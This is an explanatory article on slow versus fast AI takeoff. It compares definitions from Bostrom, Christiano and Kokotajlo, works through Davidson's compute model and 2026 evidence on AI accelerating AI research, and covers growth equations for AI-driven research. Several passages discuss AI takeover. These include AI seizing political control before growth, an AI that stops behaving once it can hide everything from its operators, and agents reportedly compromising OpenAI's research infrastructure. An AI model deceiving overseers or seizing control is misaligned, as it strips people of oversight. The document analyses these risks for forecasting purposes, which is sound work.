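# Slow AI takeoff and the disruptive technologies it could produce

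## What a slow takeoff is

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a large economic effect to far exceeding human abilities. Two points along the way are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do almost all cognitive work as well as a human professional, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. A slow takeoff lasts years, long enough for weaker systems to change the economy and speed up research before the strongest ones exist. In a fast takeoff, far stronger AI arrives before weaker AI has had much time to change the world.

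Most discussion of dangerous AI concerns three risks. In a takeover by misaligned AI, systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control that people cannot take back. In an engineered pandemic, somebody uses AI to help design and release a disease worse than natural ones. In AI-driven cyberattacks, AI finds and exploits flaws in computer systems faster than defenders can repair them. How much harm a new pathogen or hacking tool does depends heavily on the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with protecting against it. A takeoff that lasts years could add to these risks, because AI-assisted research would have time to produce other technologies that disrupt the arrangements peace or self-government depends on.

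### Two clocks

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that this is the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, based on the world economy instead of the machines. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. "Complete" means that the four years end before the single year begins. Without this condition, the test would be trivial, because output also doubles over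 any four years that contain a one-year doubling.

Christiano and Bostrom mean very different things by "slow." If output doubles over four years and then doubles again in one year, Christiano calls the takeoff slow. Bostrom would start measuring when AI reached human level, sometime during those five years, and would call the takeoff moderate if superintelligence followed within a few years. Almost nobody who now writes about a slow takeoff means one that lasts decades or centuries, as Bostrom does.

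Takeoff could also be fast by Bostrom's measure while the economy barely changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, points out that capabilities could grow rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. Some forecasters therefore measure capability directly. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts at an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends at one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), it estimates that this would take 1.5 years at full speed. Bostrom would call that moderate too. Whether it would be slow in Christiano's sense depends on what happens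 to the economy in the meantime.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If output doubles in *n* years at a steady rate, the yearly growth rate is 2^(1/*n*) − 1. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and, in October 2026, forecast 3.1% for 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). At 3.1% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double.

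| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (the 2026 rate) | 3.1% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Forecasters disagree about whether a slow takeoff is coming. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%. An addition of 0.1% would be too small to notice in the growth figures, while 30% would double output in under three years.

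A toy model shows how Christiano's test depends on the growth rate of AI output. In the model, human output stays fixed at 1, and AI output adds to it and multiplies by *g* every year. Total output begins its first one-year doubling when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2). If *g* is 3, that happens when AI produces as much as all humans do. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1% of human output to 100% of it, so total output roughly doubled and the takeoff just about counts as slow. If *g* is 10, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Total output grew by only about 12% over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

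In both cases AI output follows a smooth curve, and whether the takeoff is slow or fast depends on how steep the curve is. So a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense need not involve a sudden breakthrough, although people often use the phrase as if it did. The model also leaves out that humans and AI can make each other more productive. This favours a slow takeoff, because AI would then raise output well before it could replace anyone.

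### Whether growth has ever jumped before

In its general form, Christiano's condition is that before output doubles in *n* years, it has already doubled over some earlier period of 4*n* years or less. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts tested this against historical estimates of gross world product, the total output of all countries.

AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The second case is less certain because the records are sparse. Based on the slow growth just before that period, AI Impacts estimated that a doubling at the earlier pace would have taken around 45,000 years. The acceleration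 roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture.

A third case nearly violated the condition. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. The condition still technically holds because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output also shrank between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been recovery.

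These figures are uncertain. They come from a Wikipedia table based mostly on the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates, which go back to one million BC, and there are no direct measurements of output from 4000 BC. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong. Still, the Industrial Revolution is not among the exceptions, because growth sped up enormously but in steps that Christiano's condition allows. A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual, and its nearest precedent would be the invention of farming.

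### Slow can still be soon

A "slow" takeoff could still start soon, because the word describes how long the takeoff lasts, not when it begins. Sarma and colleagues also point out that reaching AGI soon does not imply a sudden leap from there to far stronger systems. The pace would be slow only compared with a fast takeoff. If the world economy doubled in four years, it would grow by an average of 19% a year, while India, the fastest-growing major economy, is on course for 7% in 2026, according to ABC News. At the world's current growth rate, the same doubling would take more than two decades. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), consider a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

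Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. He reasoned that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build AI that is merely very powerful, and that this will already transform a great deal. The last years before superintelligence would therefore already be strange in a slow takeoff, whereas in a fast one they would look fairly ordinary. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

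Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, objected to the word "sooner" in a transcribed 2021 exchange with Christiano. He thought the word relies on the assumption that superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios. On his graph, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the top later. He also rejected the claim that a "slightly weaker" AI would have "almost as much impact". He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

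Christiano's claim does not require superintelligence to have a fixed date, and Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't have one. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems come first whatever the final date, so anyone preparing for one has to prepare for those systems as well. Short timelines do count against the slow view, because if superintelligence is only a few years off, weaker systems have little time to spread through the economy and double its output.

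### The quarrel over output

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was corresponding author on the AI Impacts check and later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* starts from the "point of no return", the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Kokotajlo sees no strong reason for the two to arrive together, and several reasons why growth might come second.

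AI could become powerful enough to take political control before it speeds up economic growth. It would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people do to speed up the whole economy, but a single system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even at a million dollars a day. Taking power may also be faster than growth, which needs new products, factories and robots. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best research off the market, so that the technology would exist without producing growth.

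Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. For much of the world, the decisive change had come well before any economist could have seen it in world output. Kokotajlo says the analogy is far from perfect, but this one case is enough to show that a decisive change can come before growth accelerates.

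He would define a slower takeoff by conditions in the period leading up to the point of no return:

- smaller AI failures come first, and people can learn from them
- the important AI systems differ from one another
- awareness of the risk is widespread
- many projects share in the progress
- the world is already changing in strange and important ways

Kokotajlo's standard and Christiano's test could give different results in two scenarios. In the first, inventions take years to reach the market. Everybody is alarmed about AI well before it becomes uncontrollable, so the takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's standard, but growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period at around 30%. In the second, a government pools the country's computing power and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform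 the economy, and output passes Christiano's four-year test only after the important contest is over.

Regulation is another reason for growth to lag. Yudkowsky said in the 2021 exchange that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that governments may keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. The world could then have very strong AI tools for years without getting much richer, and Christiano's test would not detect them.

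The reply is that output was only a proxy. Christiano's essay treats growth as one simple consequence of powerful AI among many, and it makes the same prediction about military capability, that AI slightly weaker than the strongest would provide almost as much of it. Output is a practical measure because statisticians already track it, so the two sides can find out who was right. Kokotajlo concedes that his list has no precise criteria, and he expects it to correlate somewhat with output. New products designed by AI might also reach buyers much faster than earlier inventions did, which would shorten the delay his argument depends on.

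Economic growth is a reasonably good proxy for comparing whole scenarios, and the definition is worth keeping because anyone can check it. But growth gives poor early warning of dangerous technologies. A weapon or a codebreaking method can matter enormously while adding almost nothing to output, because its owner has no reason to sell it. Governments that waited for 19% growth before taking a slow takeoff seriously could easily miss the first dangerous inventions.

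### One such decade

The decade described below is an invented example, not a forecast. Its growth rates were chosen to meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

| Year | Growth | Output (start = 100) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | AI does much routine office work, and the growth figures look ordinary |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | Chip factories and power stations cannot keep up with demand |
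| 3 | 7% | 116 | AI plans and analyses most experiments in some sciences |
| 4 | 10% | 127 | Robots spread through warehouses and building sites |
| 5 | 14% | 145 | A state secretly tests a weapon that came out of AI-assisted research |
| 6 | 19% | 173 | Rivals learn of the weapon and rush to copy it |
| 7 | 25% | 216 | AI matches human professionals at almost all cognitive work |
| 8 | 35% | 291 | Automated factories make most of the parts for new factories |
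| 9 | 55% | 452 | Scientists can no longer follow the research in their own fields |
| 10 | 100% | 903 | AI far exceeds the best humans in almost every field |

Christiano would call this takeoff slow because output more than doubles over years five to eight, before it first doubles in a single year, in year ten. Bostrom would call it moderate, counting from year seven. The secret weapon appears in year five, three years before the first four-year doubling is complete.

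## What sets the pace, and where things stand in 2026

How long a takeoff lasts depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly the economy puts it to use. AI improves when developers buy more computing power or find better algorithms, and it improves faster once AI does part of the research. Shortages of chips, electricity and money slow this progress. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into general use, determines how soon the improvements affect economic output.

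### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson put numbers on most of these forces in a 2023 takeoff report published by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He defines takeoff as the move from AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could make the switch at a profit, and within a year if they made it a priority. Even the starting point would be a huge event, because world output was about $100 trillion a year, roughly half of it went to human labour, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion.

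Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation that goes into training an AI multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If the algorithms become twice as good, the same chips do twice as much. For the largest training run in the world:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Better software can therefore make up for a stagnant budget, and the other way round.

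Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. The evidence comes from biology and machine learning and is weak, so Davidson considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

Without help from AI, effective compute would at first grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth would later slow to 0.4 orders a year, because a developer can't keep raising its share of the world's AI chips once it uses most of them. At an average of half an order a year, growing by four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Davidson then refined this calculation in stages.

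| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Fuller model with more bottlenecks, no help from AI | about 12 years |
| Fuller model in which AI automates research and raises output | about 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | about 3 years |

In the fuller model, AI's own contribution cuts the estimated length of takeoff by more than half. The simulated takeoffs are faster still, for two reasons. Very large gaps are impossible if AGI turns out to be easy to train, which lowers the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs last less than 0.8 years, and a tenth last more than 12.5 years.

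The size of the gap matters most. In the simple version, a gap of one order of magnitude takes two years and a gap of eight takes sixteen. Takeoff is also faster if AGI is easier to build. If the largest training run uses a thousandth of the world's AI chips when takeoff starts, its developer can gain two orders of magnitude by moving to a tenth of them, without waiting for new factories.

Davidson also assumed that developers could reach AGI by scaling up and improving existing methods, that capabilities rise smoothly with research effort, and that developers do not run short of training data. The model has no delay between building an AI and deploying it. To allow for these limits, Davidson adjusted the results by eye and got the same median of three years but a wider range, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 at the 90th. Superintelligence would probably follow less than a year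 after AGI, because AGI would increase the effort going into software more than tenfold.

### What later models changed

Later forecasters focused on AI companies rather than the whole economy. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought published work by Davidson, Daniel Eth and Tom Houlden on a feedback loop that needs no new chips. Once AI does all the research on AI software, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

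With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/*r*). If *r* is 1.2, roughly the middle of Forethought's range, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until it hits some physical limit. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and progress slows. Forethought's range ran from 0.4 to 3.6, so the data were consistent with either outcome. Davidson and Houlden still thought it about 60% likely that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

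The obvious weak point is the fixed stock of chips. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing AI software takes a lot of computing power. A million AI researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand would spend much of their time waiting.

GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates how fast spending on AI would rise, which Davidson had to assume. Its simulated investors weigh what they could consume today against what automation will earn them later, and building too quickly costs them extra. In the simulations, investors who expected large returns would already have spent far more than anybody was spending in 2025.

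For *AI 2027*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened each estimate to account for the speed-up they expected from AI. Their later model separates coding from research taste, the judgement needed to pick experiments worth running. The distinction matters because AI has become good at coding much sooner than at choosing what to work on.

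### Chips, power and money

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, a gain of 0.48 orders of magnitude. Davidson's simplest calculation allowed half an order of magnitude for software, chips and spending combined, so software alone now nearly matches that total.

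Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet also increased their combined investment from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and analysts expect over $800 billion in 2026, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). If the largest training runs grew at the same rate as this spending from 2025 to 2026, they would add another 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. Effective compute would then grow by nearly 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, before counting any improvement in chips, and would cross Davidson's gap in about five years. This estimate is rough because much of the money pays for serving customers, and the algorithms figure may already include some help from AI.

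Spending can't keep doubling for long. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the American buildout at $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, which is larger relative to the economy than the railway or electrification booms. Ten times as much would be over a third of GDP. Investment by the five companies is already on course to exceed the cash their businesses generate, so they increasingly depend on lenders. Power, transmission lines and suitable sites have become as important as chips. Unless the economy starts growing much faster, spending can grow by about another factor of ten at most, and any further progress has to come from better software.

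Computing power also moves easily between uses, which weakens attempts to slow AI development. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most capable model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59% the following week, but about 85% of the freed chips went to work on other models.

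### How much of the research AI now does

According to the same report, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, in January 2026. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth of them a day, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and it wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

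A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came out in November. OpenAI estimates that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

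This activity needn't speed up research by the same amount. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. Work that used to take 16 hours now takes nine, one for coding and eight for everything else, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the job would take as long as before. OpenAI points out that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. High-level planning still made up very little of what OpenAI's agents did.

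The best outside estimate of the actual speed-up comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

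This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but the factor of two is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

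A separate calculation supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic models, this increase implies that each researcher's output more than doubled, though not that research increased eightfold. His estimate holds only if a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line of the older code, and some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

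The size of the effect surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. The acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

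*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the best case for doubt. Many forecasts extrapolate from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, found that this length had been doubling about every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year. Naam compared OpenAI's records of real work with a projection of this kind, which had the best AI of September 2026 completing 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The projection was 133 times too high, which implies a time horizon of about 12 minutes on real work.

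That result strongly undermines the benchmark as a measure of unsupervised work, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that research is speeding up. If an agent fails half the time, a researcher who can check the results can still get plenty of use from it by running several attempts and keeping one that works. Real requests also include some that no person could have finished in the estimated time. Still, an agent that can't be trusted with fifteen minutes of work needs people to supervise it, and a research process that depends on people can't accelerate to machine speed.

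### Whether progress will jump

Christiano expects AI to improve continuously because many developers are competing to make it useful, and any of them can make money from a system slightly worse than the best. A sudden leap in usefulness would mean that all of them had overlooked something very valuable. Traits can change abruptly when nobody is optimising for them, which would explain the apparent leap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, since evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to run a civilisation. Christiano thinks developers' constant effort to make AI useful will smooth out its progress.

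Yudkowsky accepts that something in the process will always be continuous, but denies that this makes the results continuous. For example, the first nuclear reactor was close to critical an hour before it reached that point, but nobody got power from it during that hour. The most worrying example in his exchange with Christiano concerns deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to behave, but it would lose that reason once it could hide everything, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour. Yudkowsky also thinks evolution counts against Christiano's view. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an ape brain into one that could learn nuclear physics, so there is at least one design in which a small improvement makes a huge range of skills possible.

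Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a jump to superintelligence from some other method that works more like the brain. Byrnes thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents, will never become superintelligent. People all share basically one brain design, and they can learn law, engineering or farming without anybody redesigning the brain for each job. Byrnes thinks that once a method like that does anything impressive, it might need no more than 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence.

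The usual answer to Byrnes is that a crude version of the new method would come first. It would probably use computing power inefficiently, and developers could combine it with language models to make it useful early. This would spread the leap over a year or more. But nobody has built the method, so the argument rests mostly on intuition.

The 2026 evidence on language models favours Christiano. AI that does part of the research arrived before AI that does all of it, and it brought a partial speed-up. Yudkowsky expected such precursors to have little effect, but they have sped up AI research considerably. This evidence has almost no bearing on Byrnes's prediction, which concerns a different kind of system. Thousands of capable agents can now search for new methods, which could even make a sudden discovery more likely.

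### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the argument about jumps is largely irrelevant. In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two computer scientists separate inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products, each of which happens at its own pace. They argue that even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, the economic effects would still take decades.

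Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Large gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Each industry had to find the right design by experiment.

Progress is slower still where mistakes can kill. A program can learn chess by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades because every round of learning had to happen on real roads at a safe scale. A sepsis-detection tool used in American hospitals looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. It had relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whom doctors have overlooked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new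 knowledge depends on experiments with people, from drug trials to economic policy.

Many AI researchers seem to share the intuition. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of such questions can move the dates by 10 to 15 years, which explains only a small part of the 69-year gap.

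Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals, courts and most offices will adopt AI slowly because they have to change how they work. Their argument is weaker for the AI companies, which had to change too. OpenAI's researchers went from using agents occasionally to relying on them every day in well under a year. They write software, can test it safely, and don't need anyone's permission to change how they work.

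The essay also treats benefits and risks as coming mostly from deployment. But in July 2026 OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This danger arose inside the developer's own systems, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection.

### Fast progress, flat output

AI can improve very quickly without raising output much, as American figures show. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how the economy would differ without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. The boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or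 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

The economy was also near full employment, so extra demand from data centres pushed up interest rates and left fewer resources for everyone else. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The estimate doesn't include the signs of higher productivity, which Furman calls "debatable and not large".

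Christiano's test uses world output, which counts an imported chip in the country that made it. But the growth figures are still small by that measure. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so even the full 1.3% is only about a third of one percent of the world's total.

Large productivity gains would have to come from people using AI in their work. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated productivity gain was a quarter of that share, between 0.125% and 0.875%. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%. Today's systems surely save more time per hour of use than those of 2024 did, but Carollo and colleagues found in mid-2026 that most firms still use AI little or not at all. They consider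 the effects on productivity small so far, and think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

METR's figures and Furman's are therefore consistent. A company that improves its models twice as fast has changed the work of a few thousand people. Economic output changes only after millions more have bought the models, learned what they are good for and reorganised their jobs around them. Impressive results can also have little market value, as with most of the mathematics AI produced in 2026.

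Flat output doesn't help us choose between the extreme views either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it because diffusion is slow, while Yudkowsky expects it because regulation and habit will hold back weaker systems until a far stronger one can act without anyone's cooperation. Both views would have predicted the economy of 2026 fairly well. Christiano's view implies that growth will pick up, so it becomes less plausible the longer AI research accelerates without that happening.

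### What to expect next

The views come apart over the next few years, mainly in how they relate growth to progress inside AI companies.

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | World growth climbs well above 3% while AI research still depends on people | AI research runs without people and growth is still ordinary |
| Yudkowsky | Growth stays near its trend until a system crosses a decisive threshold | World output doubles in four years before any such system appears |
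| Byrnes | Language models stall before they can take over AI research | Language models run AI research from start to finish |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Use of AI at work deepens gradually, however fast the models improve | Cautious industries reorganise around AI within a few years |
| Davidson and successors | The speed-up in AI research keeps rising as AI takes on more of the work | The speed-up stays near two even as agents do most of the tasks |

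The research speed-up will probably be the earliest evidence of what sets the pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year, according to Lorica, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The speed-up is also becoming harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter most for AI research are outgrowing the tests. If OpenAI gets its automated researcher in March 2028 and the pace of progress barely changes, computing power or human judgement was the constraint, and the takeoff could last many years. If the pace jumps, the economy will have had very little time to catch up.

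## How AI research turns into new technologies

Faster AI research produces better AI, but new medicines and weapons require research in other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, argue that AI will speed up those fields too. They think that once AI systems do as much research as all human researchers combined, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

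One thought experiment illustrates faster technological progress by squeezing the history of 1925–2025 into the decade after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Nobody thinks any faster, so it would feel like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### The research equation

The argument rests on a standard equation from the economics of growth:

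growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.
- *S* is research labour, the total thinking work that goes into discovery and invention.
- λ (lambda) is 0.75 and sets how much extra researchers help when they all work at once.
- β (beta) is 2.4 and sets how much harder progress gets as technology improves.
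- α (alpha) is a constant that fixes the scale, and it cancels out of every result below.

λ is less than one because some researchers duplicate each other's work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). β is positive, which means each advance makes the next one harder, presumably because people find the easy ideas first. If technology doubles, research labour has to grow about ninefold to keep up the old pace.

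The values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers grew roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at a roughly constant rate.

Progress stays steady when growth in the number of researchers offsets the growing difficulty of research, which happens when λ times the growth rate of *S* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Research labour has grown by about 4% a year, so technology should improve by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. After a hundred years at that rate, an economy gets about three and a half times as much out of the same labour and equipment, which is what "a century of progress" means in this model.

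### What ten times the pace requires

Suppose the pace suddenly rises tenfold and stays there for a decade. S^0.75 has to become ten times as large, so research labour has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. The difficulty of finding new ideas then also grows ten times as fast. To keep up, research labour has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. By the end, research labour has to be about 620 times its original level.

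In practice, research labour would not jump suddenly. If it grew steadily, the early years would contribute little, so the final total would have to be higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it would need to grow by around 100% a year, or a thousandfold over the decade. Solving the equation exactly gives somewhat higher figures, about 120% a year or 2,700-fold.

The answer also depends on λ, which is hard to measure. If λ were 0.5, the bottom of the range that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, the initial jump would be a hundredfold and the 620 would become about 2,900. If λ were 1, the total would be about 290. There is some reason to expect a high λ for AI. The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers comes from the profession taking in less able people as it grew, which wouldn't happen with AI because every copy of an AI researcher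 is as able as the first.

### How much research labour AI could supply

AI companies can add research labour by buying more chips to run their models or by making each model cheaper to run. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. At those rates, the number of AI researchers of a fixed ability that companies could run would grow 25-fold a year.

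Rapid growth in AI research labour adds little to total research while AI does only a small share of the work. Suppose AI research labour grows fivefold a year and human research labour grows by 4%. Total research labour rises by only 8% over the next year if AI does 1% of the world's research, but triples if AI does half. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse start counting their decade when AI and human research labour are about equal.

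They then consider two scenarios for the ten years that follow. In the cautious one, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not set off a feedback loop in its own software. In the aggressive one, AI does set off this feedback loop.

| Growth per year | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | none | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× | 5× |
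| Computing power for running AI | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research labour | 5× | 25× |
| AI research labour over the whole decade | about 10 million× | about 100 trillion× |

Even the cautious scenario would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade by the paper's calculation, though an exact solution gives about 280. The diminishing returns are severe, since ten million times the research labour makes progress only about 30 times as fast, but the increase in labour is so large that the claim still holds. (A later passage of the paper puts the cautious increase at ten billion, but the growth rates support ten million.)

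The cautious scenario still assumes a thousandfold increase in the computing power that runs AI, which looks optimistic because spending on data centres has little room left to grow. But if that computing power grew only tenfold over the decade, the equation would still give about 175 years of progress, so the claim doesn't depend much on the exact supply of AI researchers. The bigger uncertainty is whether more thinking is enough to produce new technologies.

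### Adding laboratories

Research also needs instruments, pilot plants and people to run experiments. To include them, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research labour into two inputs:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

*C* stands for thinking and *P* for everything physical. The 0.7 comes from American figures, in which labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending.

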